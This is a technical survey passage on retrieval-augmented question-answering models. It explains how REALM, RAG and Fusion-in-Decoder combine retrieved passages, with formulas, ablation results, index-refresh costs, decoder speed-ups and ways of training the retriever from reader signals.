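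One example sentence says that an equilateral triangle can be constructed with compass and straightedge because 3 is a "Fermat" prime. When "Fermat" is blanked out, BERT, which has no retrieved text, gives the word a probability of about $10^{-14}$. When REALM's reader is given a passage saying that 257 is a Fermat prime, the probability is almost 1. Summed over all eight candidate passages, each weighted by the retriever, the probability is 0.129, which implies that the retriever gave roughly 13% of its weight to passages that helpful.

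How well the retriever learns depends heavily on which words are masked. BERT's original training masks tokens at random, and many of them are words like "of" that can be predicted from the rest of the sentence. No passage can improve such a prediction, so the example contains almost no information about which passages are good. Salient span masking avoids this by masking only names, found with a tagging network, and dates, found with a simple text pattern.

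Even some names are easy to guess, so REALM adds an empty "null document" to the candidates. If the reader can fill the blank without help, the weight can go to the null document, and no real passage gets undeserved credit. The null document also provides a baseline for measuring how much a passage $z$ helps, which is $\log p(y\mid x,z) - \log p(y\mid x,\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is the null document. Guu and colleagues found that this difference grew steadily over pre-training and predicted later question-answering accuracy better than the overall log-likelihood did.

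When the masked sentences also come from Wikipedia, the store contains each original sentence unmasked. REALM excludes the passage with that sentence from the search, because otherwise the retriever would learn to look for exact copies rather than related facts.

### The cold start

The gradient is useful only if some of the retrieved passages are relevant. An untrained retriever returns unrelated text, so the reader learns to ignore it. Then $p(y\mid x,z)$ is the same for every passage, every $r(z)$ is zero, and the retriever stops improving. To avoid this, Guu and colleagues first trained the retriever on ORQA's inverse cloze task, which needs no labels.

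Sachan, Patwary and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Training of Neural Retrievers for Open-Domain Question Answering*, measured how far each stage gets. They tested retrievers of DPR's size on Natural Questions and counted how often the top 20 passages contained the answer:

| Training of the retriever | Top-20 accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT, with no training for retrieval | 9.4 |
| Inverse cloze task | 50.6 |
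| Inverse cloze task, then masked salient spans | 59.8 |
| BERT, then questions with marked passages | 79.0 |
| All three stages in sequence | 82.1 |

Training a retriever without labels therefore closes most of the gap between BERT and a supervised retriever, but the remaining gap is still large. With tens of thousands of labelled questions available, the compute-intensive salient-span stage added almost nothing, because the inverse cloze task followed by supervised training already reached 81.8. That stage helped much more when Sachan and colleagues kept only a few percent of the labelled questions.

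A retriever can still fail in training after a good start. In early experiments with RAG on story generation, Lewis and colleagues found that the retriever sometimes "collapsed" and returned the same passages for every input. The generator then ignored the passages, and the system did no better than its language model alone. They suggest that stories depend less on specific facts, and that long outputs may give the retriever a less informative gradient.

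### An index that goes out of date

REALM trains its passage encoder, so its index keeps going out of date. Re-encoding all 13 million passages after each step would take far longer than the training itself.

Guu and colleagues ran two jobs in parallel. A trainer updated the weights and periodically sent a copy to an index builder, which used that copy to encode all the passages while training continued. The builder sent back a new index about every 500 steps, or roughly 400 times over the whole run.

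Between index refreshes, the trainer uses the old vectors only to choose the top $k$ passages. It re-encodes those passages with the current weights before computing $p(z\mid x)$ and the gradient. A stale index can therefore miss good passages, but it does not distort the probabilities of the ones it finds.

The ablations remove or change one part of the design at a time to show how much each part contributes. These results are for the development questions of Natural Questions, and the last column gives the percentage of questions for which the top five passages contained the answer before any fine-tuning on questions. The baseline, ORQA, has the same structure but lacks REALM's pre-training.

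| Version | EM | Top-5 accuracy before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Full REALM | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| REALM's retriever with ORQA's reader | 37.4 | 38.5 |
| ORQA's retriever with REALM's reader | 35.3 | 13.9 |
| ORQA | 31.3 | 13.9 |
| REALM with random spans masked | 35.3 | 26.1 |
| REALM with random tokens masked | 32.3 | 24.2 |
| REALM with an index 30 times staler | 28.7 | 15.1 |

Most of the gain comes from the retriever, which adds 6.1 points on its own. Masking random tokens removes nearly all of the gain. With the very stale index, the model scored 2.6 points below ORQA, so skipping the pre-training would have been better.

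### When can the index stay fixed?

Guu and colleagues froze REALM's passage encoder during fine-tuning on questions, because pre-training had already produced good passage vectors.

Later experiments suggest that this is the deciding condition. *A Fresh Take on Stale Embeddings* (Monath, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2024) compares a fully frozen retriever with one trained along with the reader, re-encoding all 28 million passages every 500 steps. When the retriever started from GTR, an encoder already trained on a large collection of questions and answers, freezing it lowered the Natural Questions score from 52.4 to 48.4 EM. When it started from plain T5, the frozen version scored 13.3 and the trained one 48.3. A reader with no retrieval scored 25.4, so the useless passages from the frozen T5 retriever made the reader less accurate.

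Monath and colleagues also found a way to train the passage encoder without refreshing the index. They added a small corrector network that estimates the current encoder's output from each outdated vector. The corrector learns from the few passages that the encoder processes anyway at each step, and it is small enough to run on all the stored vectors. With it, the model scored 52.3 from the GTR start and 48.1 from the T5 start, almost the same as with full refreshes. Results on the other datasets were less even. On TriviaQA, for example, the corrector was about two points behind full refreshes from the T5 start.

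Refreshing a large index is still slow on modern hardware. In *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) needed six hours on four A100 GPUs to rebuild an index of 24 million Wikipedia passages. Rebuilding it every 100 steps would have added 1,200 hours to a single experiment. For a dialogue task with a store of 68,000 passages, a rebuild took less than two minutes. Refreshing that smaller index every 100 steps raised the share of queries for which the right passage ranked first from 39.0% to 47.8% under RAG's training objective. Wikipedia's size is therefore part of the reason for keeping an index fixed, and there is little reason to do so for a small private collection.

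### How good was REALM?

On the Natural Questions test set, REALM scored 40.4 EM when the masked sentences came from news articles and 39.2 when they came from Wikipedia. ORQA scored 33.3 with the same fine-tuning procedure. REALM also beat the largest closed-book T5, which had over thirty times as many parameters. REALM read only five passages per question, while many earlier systems retrieved 20 to 80.

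These scores understate what the design could do. Balachandran, Vaswani and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Simple and Efficient ways to Improve REALM* that Guu and colleagues had fine-tuned REALM on one 12 GB GPU, one question at a time. Balachandran's team scored 39.4 with that procedure. They raised the score to 42.8 without changing the model, by using larger batches, exact instead of approximate search, and ten passages per question in training. Adding human-marked passages to the training signal brought it to 43.2, and reading 100 passages at test time brought it to 44.8. A difference of a few points between REALM and a later system could therefore easily come from the training budget.

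### RAG: the same sum for generated text

REALM extracts short answers, but Lewis and colleagues wanted a model that could write any text. They built RAG from existing parts, with DPR as the retriever and BART-large, which has about 400 million parameters, as the generator. RAG needs no special pre-training. It trains directly on a task's inputs and outputs, while the passage encoder and the index stay fixed.

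An output of several tokens raises a question that a single blank does not, namely whether one passage must account for the entire output. Lewis and colleagues tried both possibilities. RAG-Sequence computes the probability of the complete output under each passage and then averages:

$$p_{\text{Seq}}(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\in\text{top-}k}p(z\mid x)\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(y_i\mid x,z,y_{<i}).$$

RAG-Token averages over the passages at every token and then multiplies the averages:

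$$p_{\text{Tok}}(y\mid x)\approx\prod_{i=1}^{N}\,\sum_{z\in\text{top-}k}p(z\mid x)\,p(y_i\mid x,z,y_{<i}).$$

Suppose there are two passages with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and the answer has two tokens. With the first passage, the generator gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With the second passage, it gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each passage supports one half of the answer. RAG-Sequence gives

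$$0.6\,(0.9\times0.1)+0.4\,(0.1\times0.9)=0.09,$$

while RAG-Token gives

$$(0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1)\,(0.6\times0.1+0.4\times0.9)=0.58\times0.42\approx0.244.$$

RAG-Token is therefore better suited to outputs that draw on several passages. But when two passages support different answers, the model can start with one answer and finish with the other. For an output of one token, such as a verdict on a claim, the RAG-Token and RAG-Sequence formulas are identical.

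In one of Lewis and colleagues' examples, RAG-Token wrote a quiz clue for "Hemingway" that named two novels. One retrieved passage mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* and another *A Farewell to Arms*. Each passage's weight, given the output, peaked at the start of the title it mentioned, and the weights evened out after the first word of each title. BART could complete both titles without any passage, so the retrieved text seems to have prompted the generator to recall titles already stored in its parameters.

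### Finding the most probable output

Neither formula gives a way to find the best output. Language models usually use beam search, which extends several partial outputs one token at a time and keeps only the most probable few. RAG-Token produces one probability for each possible next token, so beam search works unchanged.

RAG-Sequence scores complete outputs, so Lewis and colleagues run a separate beam search for each passage and pool the results. An output found with one passage may be missing from the beam of another. Thorough decoding runs the generator again to compute the missing probability, while fast decoding sets it to zero. Suppose an answer has probability 0.3 under a passage of weight 0.6, and 0.2 under a passage of weight 0.4 whose beam missed it. Thorough decoding gives the answer $0.18+0.08=0.26$, and fast decoding gives it 0.18. Lewis and colleagues used thorough decoding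 with 50 passages for short answers. They used fast decoding for longer texts because thorough decoding did not improve the results.

### What RAG gained

RAG-Sequence scored 44.5 EM on Natural Questions and RAG-Token 44.1, compared with 41.5 for DPR and its extractive reader. On TriviaQA's usual test set, RAG-Sequence scored 56.8, slightly below the 57.9 that Lewis and colleagues list for DPR. Generating answers helps most clearly when retrieval fails. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer to a Natural Questions question, RAG was still right 11.8% of the time, while an extractive reader would have scored zero. Some of these answers may have come from indirect clues in the passages, and others from BART's weights.

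Learning without marked passages contributes less to RAG than to REALM, because RAG starts with DPR, a retriever already trained on marked passages for Natural Questions and TriviaQA. On the Natural Questions development set, RAG-Sequence scored 41.2 with the retriever frozen and 44.0 when the query encoder was trained with the latent-document objective, a gain of 2.8 points. With BM25 in place of DPR, the score was 31.8.

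The FEVER fact-checking task is a fairer test of learning without labels, since neither DPR nor RAG trained on its marked evidence. Training RAG's query encoder raised accuracy from 72.9% to 74.5%. In 71% of cases, RAG's top passage came from an article that annotators had marked as evidence. But retrieving with BM25 gave slightly higher accuracy, 75.1%, perhaps because FEVER's claims contain many names.

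Lewis and colleagues also tried three variants of REALM's null document in RAG, but none improved performance. For Bing questions that Wikipedia could not help answer, RAG had learned to retrieve the same set of passages each time, which apparently served the same purpose as a null document.

To test longer outputs, they trained RAG-Token and plain BART to write clues in the style of the quiz show Jeopardy, where the clue states a fact and the contestant must name what it describes. Human evaluators compared 452 pairs of clues. They judged RAG's clue more factual in 42.7% of the pairs and BART's in 7.1%. Both were good in 11.7%, both were poor in 17.7%, and the evaluators reached no majority on the rest. They also judged RAG's clue more specific in 37.4% of the pairs and BART's in 16.8%. This is good evidence that retrieval reduces factual errors in generated text. The comparison doesn't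 test whether summing over passages is the best way to use them, because BART had no passages.

### What separate reading cannot do

The generator in RAG never sees two passages at once. If a question asks which of two writers was born first and each passage gives one birth date, neither passage is enough to settle the answer. Averaging does not help, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term:

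$$p_{\text{Seq}}(y\mid x)\le\max_z\,p(y\mid x,z).$$

RAG-Token can switch passages between tokens, but it predicts each token from one passage at a time, so it can't compare the two dates either. The sum can, however, add up support when several passages point to the same answer.

Sachan and colleagues compared separate and joint reading, using the same T5 reader and the same initial retriever for both. In separate reading, the reader processed each passage on its own and the model summed the results. In joint reading, the decoder used cross-attention over all the passages together, as in Fusion-in-Decoder. With the larger models, joint reading scored 51.4 EM on Natural Questions, compared with 48.1 for separate reading, and 68.3 on TriviaQA, compared with 59.6.

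However, separate reading was better for training the retriever. With smaller models, and with only the query encoder trained in both versions, the share of Natural Questions questions with an answer in the top passage rose from 48.4% to 54.5% with separate reading, but only to 51.1% with joint reading. This makes sense because the formula for $r(z)$ uses a separate prediction from each passage. Joint reading produces a single prediction, so it is harder to tell which passages helped.

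A comparison on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia articles, looks even worse for RAG but is less informative. *Answering Complex Open-Domain Questions with Multi-Hop Dense Retrieval* (2020) extended RAG to search twice and sum over pairs of passages. The extended RAG scored 51.2 EM, compared with 61.7 for Fusion-in-Decoder. The comparison is less informative because this version of RAG read two passages together, its generator was half the size of Fusion-in-Decoder's, and it had 16 pairs of passages instead of 50.

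### What the top-k cut costs

The sum over $k$ passages is only an approximation, and Cao and colleagues note that it makes the gradient biased. Their remedy, JSA-RAG, adds a second retriever for use in training only. This one sees the correct answer along with the question, so it can look for passages that support the answer. Let $q(z\mid x,y)$ be the probability it gives a passage. For each passage it proposes, the method computes

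$$w(z)=\frac{p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)}{q(z\mid x,y)}$$

and accepts the passage with probability $\min\{1,\,w(z)/w(\tilde z)\}$, where $\tilde z$ is the passage it currently holds. If it rejects the proposal, it keeps $\tilde z$. Over many proposals, the passages it holds approximate a sample from $p(z\mid x,y)$, and training then treats them as if an annotator had marked them as relevant.

With Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, as the generator, RAG's original objective reached 50.5 EM on Natural Questions and 72.8 on TriviaQA, while JSA-RAG reached 51.1 and 75.2. So the cut to the top $k$ lowers accuracy somewhat, but RAG's simple version is hard to beat by much. JSA-RAG's calculations also cover only the top ten passages from each of its two retrievers, so it only reduces the problem.

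### How "RAG" became a general term

Writers sometimes apply today's wider meaning of "RAG" to the 2020 paper. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), for example, cites Lewis and colleagues for a basic pipeline that joins all the retrieved passages to the query in a single input, whereas the 2020 model paired the query with each passage separately. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark for measuring uncertainty, counts Fusion-in-Decoder as a form of RAG. The older meaning survives mainly in technical comparisons such as *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025), which distinguishes summing over passages from concatenating them. According to Cao and colleagues, developers also now commonly train the retriever and the generator separately, so in such systems the generator's success or failure no longer affects what the retriever learns.

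## What is gained by combining many passages in the decoder?

RAG's generator reads one passage at a time, so it can add up support from several passages but can't combine facts from them. Izacard and Grave removed this limit with Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD). Like RAG, it encodes each passage separately, but its decoder reads all the encodings at once.

### From passages to an answer

FiD uses an ordinary pre-trained T5 and changes only the route that text takes through it.

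1. A retriever, either DPR or BM25, finds 100 passages.
2. The system joins the question to each passage and its title, using the labels "question:", "title:" and "context:", and cuts long passages to 250 tokens. This gives 100 short texts, $b_1,\dots,b_{100}$.
3. The encoder processes each text by itself and produces one vector per token.
4. The system stacks all these vectors into one matrix, $X=[\text{Enc}(b_1);\dots;\text{Enc}(b_{100})]$. The decoder generates the answer token by token, with cross-attention to the whole of $X$ in every layer.

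If each text is 250 tokens long, $X$ has 25,000 rows. Because every text includes the question, the encoder can pick out what matters for that question, but this also means that the encodings can't be computed in advance. (Some recent decoder-only systems also encode passages separately but leave the question out, so that they can store and reuse the results.)

Each cross-attention operation in FiD's decoder applies a single softmax over the tokens of all 100 passages, so more weight on one passage means less on the others. RAG weights passages by the retriever's scores, whereas FiD's decoder computes the weights itself, and they can differ between layers and between output tokens. The decoder can also combine facts from different passages, for example to compare two writers' birth dates.

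Training needs only questions and answers. It raises the probability of the correct answer given all the passages, while the retriever stays frozen.

### What does separate encoding save?

Self-attention over one text of 250 tokens requires $250^2=62{,}500$ scores per layer, so encoding 100 such texts separately requires 6.25 million. Joining them before encoding would produce one text of 25,000 tokens, which requires 625 million scores. Joining $n$ equally long texts multiplies the number of scores by $n$.

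The saving in total computation is smaller, because attention scores are only part of the encoder's work. De Jong, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2022), in *FiDO*, estimate the multiplications in one encoder layer as

$$12\,n_s d^2+2\,n_s n_p d,$$

where $n_s$ is the total number of tokens, $n_p$ is the number of tokens encoded together and $d$ is the length of the vectors. The first term covers operations on each token separately, so it doesn't depend on how the text is divided. With $d=1{,}024$, as in T5-large, the second term is only about 4% of the total when $n_p=250$. If $n_p=25{,}000$, the total is nearly five times as large. That is still a serious cost, and the hundredfold increase in scores also takes up memory.

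Joining the passages was also a problem at the time because most models had been trained on short inputs. In *FiE*, Kedia, Zaidi and Lee (2022) joined ten passages into an input of about 1,500 tokens for a model pre-trained on at most 512. That model scored 41.6 EM on Natural Questions, while their own method, which keeps the passages separate, scored 49.1 with ten passages. They suspect that the model had too little training on positions beyond 512.

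FiD still scores every output token against all 25,000 encoded tokens. A five-token answer requires only 125,000 scores per layer, but fetching the stored vectors from memory makes generation slow.

### How much did accuracy improve?

The table gives EM on the usual test sets. The parameter counts are for the reader or generator only.

| System | Parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
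| DPR with an extractive reader | 110 million | 41.5 | 57.9 |
| RAG-Sequence | 400 million | 44.5 | 56.8 |
| FiD, base | 220 million | 48.2 | 65.0 |
| FiD, large | 770 million | 51.4 | 67.6 |

The smaller FiD beat RAG with about half the parameters, so size doesn't explain its advantage. But the two systems also differ in their pre-trained models and in how many passages they read. The comparison by Sachan and colleagues is better evidence that joint reading helps, because it kept the reader and the initial retriever the same.

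Izacard and Grave also compared FiD with closed-book T5, which has no text store. With passages from BM25, a simple keyword search, the 770-million-parameter FiD scored 44.1 on Natural Questions. The 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 36.6, despite having more than fourteen times as many parameters and extra pre-training on salient spans.

The Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) paper adds that its system and the closed-book model need roughly the same amount of memory. This is plausible for the BM25 version, since the closed-book model's weights take about 44 GB at 32 bits each. But a dense index is much larger than the text it covers. *A Memory Efficient Baseline for Open Domain Question Answering* (2020) reports that the vectors for 26 million Wikipedia passages take 75 GB and a complete FiD system takes 81 GB. It then shortens the vectors to 256 numbers, stores each number in 2 bits, and drops 8 million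 passages from articles that a classifier rates as unlikely to be useful. The compressed system takes 5.1 GB and scores 53.6 on Natural Questions, 1.1 points below the full system. At equal memory, storing passages therefore works clearly better than storing knowledge in weights, at least for questions like these.

### Why do more passages help?

Going from 10 to 100 passages raised FiD's score by 3.5 points on the development set of Natural Questions and by 6 points on that of TriviaQA, whereas most extractive readers peak at around 10 to 20 passages. Izacard and Grave take this as evidence that models that generate text are good at combining information from many passages.

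Part of the gain arises because a longer list is more likely to include a passage with the answer. Extractive readers also get this benefit, yet most of them stop improving as the list grows, so the difference must come from the reader.

Kedia and colleagues built an extractive reader, FiE, that keeps improving up to 100 passages, so generating the answer is probably not what lets a reader benefit from many passages. They add ten vectors to the encoder. In every layer, these vectors attend to all tokens of all passages, and the tokens of each passage attend to them. This lets information pass between passages with about 10% more computation. FiE also computes one softmax over the candidate answers from all passages, so that they compete directly, and adds up the probabilities of identical answers.

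For a reader with 110 million parameters, the shared softmax alone raised the Natural Questions score from 45.7 to 48.0, and the extra vectors alone raised it to 48.9. Using both raised it to 54.9, a gain of 9.2 points, while the two separate gains add up to only 5.5. FiE with 330 million parameters scored 58.4, compared with 53.7 for FiD with 770 million parameters and passages from the same retriever. On TriviaQA, FiD was slightly ahead, at 72.1 to 71.6. The main advantage of joint reading therefore seems to come from exchanging information between passages and weighing them against each other, which a model can do without a decoder. However, FiE can only copy its answers from the passages, so it doesn't suit tasks that require new wording.

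### What separate encoding misses

FiD's encoder can't use one passage to interpret another. Suppose the question is where the director of *Jaws* was born. One passage says that Steven Spielberg directed the film, and another says that Spielberg was born in Cincinnati. When the encoder processes the second passage, nothing in its input connects Spielberg to *Jaws*. Unless the model learned the connection in training, the decoder has to make it from encodings that may have lost the relevant details.

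In *Modeling Multi-hop Question Answering as Single Sequence Prediction*, Yavuz, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) measured this weakness on questions that need facts from more than one passage. In their HotpotQA test, each question came with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant, and FiD scored 64.4 EM. Training the model to write out the titles of the relevant passages and the numbers of the key sentences before the answer raised the score to 65.8. They then took the passage that this model had chosen as the starting point and encoded it together with each of the others, which raised the score to 72.7. On IIRC, a similar dataset, the three scores were 63.4, 65.2 and 68.1.

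Most of the improvement came with paired encoding. Some of it may come from identifying the starting passage rather than from the pairing, because the final version can use the first model's choice.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling In-Context Demonstrations with Structured Attention*, found a similar but smaller weakness when they gave FiD solved examples of a task instead of retrieved passages. FiD's accuracy tended to level off as they added examples. They built an alternative encoder in which information passes between examples through the test question in every layer. It outperformed FiD in 18 of 28 settings, and its computation also grows only linearly with the number of examples.

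Separate encoding also hides the order of the passages from the decoder. T5 represents order through the distance between tokens in self-attention, as Cai and colleagues explain, and FiD has no self-attention between passages. Shuffling the passages therefore leaves the answer unchanged. The model can't favour a passage for its place in the input, but it also can't tell which passage the retriever ranked first.

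The decoder must select among passages by their content, and it can rely on the wrong ones. *Merging Generated and Retrieved Knowledge for Open-Domain QA* (2023) describes a test of a FiD reader on questions for which the retrieved passages contained the right answer and passages written by a language model did not. The reader received both kinds of passage, and 65% of its answers were phrases found in the generated ones. The suggested reason is that generated passages often address the question more directly, which makes an answer easier to extract.

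### Why training passages matter

Training on 100 passages per question takes a lot of compute, so Izacard and Grave trained versions of the base model on fewer passages and tested them on 100. They then trained each version for another 1,000 steps on 100 passages. The table gives EM on the development questions before and after this extra training.

| Passages in training | Natural Questions, before | TriviaQA, before | Natural Questions, after | TriviaQA, after |
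|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.8 | 58.1 | 45.0 | 64.2 |
| 10 | 42.3 | 61.1 | 45.3 | 63.6 |
| 25 | 45.3 | 63.2 | 46.0 | 64.2 |
| 50 | 45.7 | 64.2 | 46.0 | 64.3 |
| 100 | 46.5 | 64.7 | – | – |

The extra steps recovered most of the loss. Reaching 46.0 on Natural Questions this way took 147 GPU hours, compared with 425 for training on 100 passages throughout.

These results don't show why a reader trained on five passages does so poorly with 100. The top five passages are more likely to be relevant than the next 95, so a shorter list usually has a larger share of relevant passages as well as fewer passages overall. Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada (2024), in *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*, varied the number and the share separately. They built inputs with chosen numbers of relevant and irrelevant passages, counting a passage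 as relevant if it contained the answer and a question-answering model could get the answer from it.

The share of relevant passages mattered much more than the total number. The table shows exact match (EM) scores on Natural Questions for reader models trained and tested on ten passages. Scores are high because every input contains at least one relevant passage.

| Relevant passages in training | Tested with 1 | Tested with 2 | Tested with 3 |
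|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.8 | 82.9 | 88.6 |
| 2 | 65.0 | 85.5 | 92.2 |
| 3 | 53.9 | 83.4 | 93.0 |
| Equal mix of 1, 2 and 3 | 68.3 | 84.6 | 90.7 |

Each reader did best on the share of relevant passages it had trained on. The reader trained with three relevant passages lost the most when only one was relevant, probably because it had learned to spread its attention too widely. When Akimoto and colleagues tested readers on 60 passages, 3 of them relevant, the reader trained with one relevant passage in ten gave the relevant ones 21.8% of its attention in the ninth layer, while the reader trained with three in ten gave them 11.3%. Equal attention to all 60 passages would have given them 5%.

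To check that attention was a cause, they fixed the ratio of attention between relevant and irrelevant passages at test time. This reduced the differences between the readers. They also found an adjustment that doesn't require knowing which passages are relevant. If $a_i$ is the share of attention on passage $i$, they replace it with

$$a_i'=\frac{a_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j a_j^{1/T}}.$$

Setting $T=2$ evens out attention, so shares of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.67 and 0.33, while a value below 1 makes attention more selective. Adjusting $T$ improved readers on inputs unlike those they were trained on. This required no retraining, but choosing $T$ required some questions with known answers. All these experiments used T5-base, so it's unclear whether larger readers are as sensitive.

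This sensitivity probably explains much of the loss from training on five passages. It also makes a retriever overfitted to its training questions a problem for the reader, which then trains on better passages than it will get in use. Hofstätter, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FiD-Light*, checked for this overfitting when they trained a retriever. At the highest learning rate they tried, the share of relevant TriviaQA passages found in the top 40 was 39% lower on new questions than on the training questions. They chose a lower rate, which reduced the gap to 9% without reducing accuracy on new questions.

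### Why is the decoder slow, and can it be faster?

Hofstätter and colleagues found that a base-size FiD with 40 passages spends 93% of its time in the decoder, even though de Jong and colleagues estimate that the decoder does only about a sixth as much arithmetic as the encoder.

The bottleneck is memory. Each decoder layer derives two vectors from every encoded token, a key for computing attention scores and a value for the weighted sum. For T5-large with 25,000 tokens, the keys and values of all 24 layers take about 2.5 GB at 16 bits per number, compared with about 1.5 GB for the model's weights. The chip has to read all of them for every output token, and it does very little arithmetic on each. Answering several questions at once spreads out the cost of reading the weights, but each question has its own keys and values. For a batch of $b$ questions, the ratio of memory traffic to arithmetic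 in cross-attention is roughly

$$\frac{1}{b}+\frac{n_s}{d}.$$

T5-base uses vectors of 768 numbers, so with 40 passages of 256 tokens, $n_s/d$ is about 13. Computing efficiently on such hardware requires a ratio far below 1.

FiD-Light reduces $n_s$ by encoding each passage in full but passing only the first $k$ of its vectors to the decoder. These vectors can hold information about the rest of the passage because self-attention has already mixed information across the tokens, and the encoder learns during training to put the important information there. Hofstätter and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 1 to 64, with inputs of up to 384 tokens. FiD-Light with 40 passages was faster than FiD with ten.

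Hofstätter and colleagues used KILT's stricter scores, which also require the right pages at the top of the ranking. With T5-base, FiD-Light scored 24.1 on HotpotQA and FiD scored 26.1. On TriviaQA, the scores were 37.6 and 39.5. FiD-Light lost only 0.2 points on FEVER, where the output is only a verdict. A FiD-Light built on the much larger T5-XL scored 28.7 on HotpotQA and 43.8 on TriviaQA, and they treat it as comparable in speed to the base-size FiD. Larger and slower FiD readers still gave more accurate answers. On KILT's version of Natural Questions, Atlas, which uses a FiD reader with 100 passages, scored 61.3 EM, compared with 58.4 for the largest FiD-Light.

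FiDO keeps all the encoded tokens but reads them less often. It has cross-attention in only one of every six decoder layers. It also uses multi-query attention, in which all attention heads (the parallel attention operations within a layer) share one set of keys and values. With 12 heads, this divides the problematic term $n_s/d$ by 12. The time saved pays for a larger decoder. De Jong and colleagues measured the effect of these changes with a base-size encoder and 40 passages:

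| Reader | Time per question (ms) | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 101.8 | 46.5 | 65.8 | 41.8 |
| FiD-Light, one sixth of the vectors | 28.3 | 36.3 | 54.5 | 30.8 |
| FiD, cross-attention in one layer of six | 29.5 | 45.8 | 65.3 | 41.0 |
| The same, with multi-query attention | 14.4 | 46.3 | 64.9 | 41.0 |
| FiDO, with an XL decoder as well | 15.8 | 48.2 | 67.3 | 46.8 |

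The first two FiDO changes make the model seven times as fast and lower its score by less than a point on each dataset. FiD-Light loses about ten points in this test, much more than in its own paper. De Jong and colleagues suggest that FiD-Light's multi-task training, which they did not repeat, may reduce the loss. The KILT scores also depend on ranking, so the two sets of losses aren't directly comparable.

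The larger decoder adds little time per question only when the system answers many questions at once. For a single question, it raised the total time from 35 to 117 milliseconds, because the chip has to load all of the decoder's weights for one short answer. FiDO with a large encoder and an even larger decoder scored 53.2 on the Natural Questions test set, compared with 51.5 for de Jong and colleagues' own FiD-large. They had to pre-train FiDO from scratch because its decoder doesn't match the released T5 models, whereas FiD can start from a public checkpoint.

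## Can the reader teach the retriever?

REALM and RAG train the retriever using how likely the correct output is given each passage separately. A Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) reader takes in all the passages together and gives one likelihood for the whole set, so we can't tell from it which passages helped. Several methods recover a score for each passage from such a reader and train the retriever on those scores instead of human labels.

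### Attention as a label

Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering*, took the scores from the decoder's cross-attention. They assumed that the more strongly the decoder attends to a passage, the more useful the passage is. Let $\alpha_{j,\ell,h}$ be the score, before the softmax, of input token $j$ in layer $\ell$ and attention head $h$ when the decoder produces the first token of the answer. A passage's score is the average over its tokens and over all layers and heads, and a softmax turns the scores of the retrieved passages into a target distribution $t$:

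$$G(z)=\underset{j\in z,\;\ell,\;h}{\text{mean}}\;\alpha_{j,\ell,h},\qquad t(z)=\frac{e^{G(z)}}{\sum_{z'}e^{G(z')}}.$$

The retriever trains to match the target by minimising the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$\text{KL}(t\,\|\,p)=\sum_z t(z)\log\frac{t(z)}{p(z\mid x)}.$$

Training changes each passage's retrieval score in proportion to $t(z)-p(z\mid x)$, the difference between the passage's target probability and the probability the retriever currently gives it. REALM's update has the same form, but it computes the target using Bayes' rule rather than the reader's attention.

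In a simple test, the reader's attention ranked passages better than DPR did, which suggests that attention is a useful signal. With 100 passages from DPR, the reader scored 48.2 EM on Natural Questions. With only ten of those passages, it scored 42.9 when they were DPR's top ten and 46.8 when they were the ten that had received the most attention.

Attention scores exist only for passages that the reader has processed, so training runs in cycles. Each cycle trains a reader on the current passages, computes the attention scores, trains the retriever on those scores and then retrieves new passages. The table gives results on the development questions of Natural Questions when training starts from passages retrieved by either BM25 or a BERT encoder not trained for retrieval.

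| Cycles completed | Top-20 accuracy, BM25 start | EM, BM25 start | Top-20 accuracy, BERT start | EM, BERT start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.3 | 41.2 | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 76.4 | 46.8 | 32.2 | 16.9 |
| 2 | 80.4 | 47.9 | 51.1 | 28.6 |
| 3 | 80.0 | 46.2 | 67.8 | 39.3 |

The method recovers surprisingly well from a starting point as useless as BERT, but after three cycles the system still scored below one that had used BM25. Starting with DPR's passages gave the best results. With the 770-million-parameter reader, it raised the original FiD's test scores from 51.4 to 54.4 on Natural Questions and from 67.6 to 72.5 on TriviaQA.

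When no passages have been marked as relevant, DPR trains on a passage that contains the answer. It can't do this when the answer doesn't appear word for word in the text, as with many answers in NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts. Attention distillation still improved results on NarrativeQA, raising ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the reference answer, from 30.3 to 32.0.

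### Scoring passages one at a time

Instead of interpreting attention, Sachan, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Training of Multi-Document Reader and Retriever*, ran the same reader in two ways. The reader processes all $K$ retrieved passages together to learn to answer, and then processes each passage alone to produce a score for the retriever. Their method, EMDR², maximises

$$\log p(y\mid x,Z)+\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{SG}\big(p(y\mid x,z_k)\big)\,p(z_k\mid x),$$

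where $Z$ is the set $\{z_1,\dots,z_K\}$. SG stands for stop-gradient, which means that training treats the enclosed quantity as a constant. The first term therefore trains only the reader, and the second trains only the retriever. Without the stop-gradient, the reader would also train to answer from single passages, which it never has to do in use. The stop-gradient saves computation and memory as well, because the single-passage runs need no backward pass.

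The second term is the objective of REALM and RAG, so the retriever gets the same gradient as before. Sachan and colleagues reached it through expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating hidden variables and updating the model. The hidden variable is a set of passages. There are far too many possible sets to sum over, so Sachan and colleagues approximated a set's probability by adding the probabilities of its members, as if each passage contributed independently.

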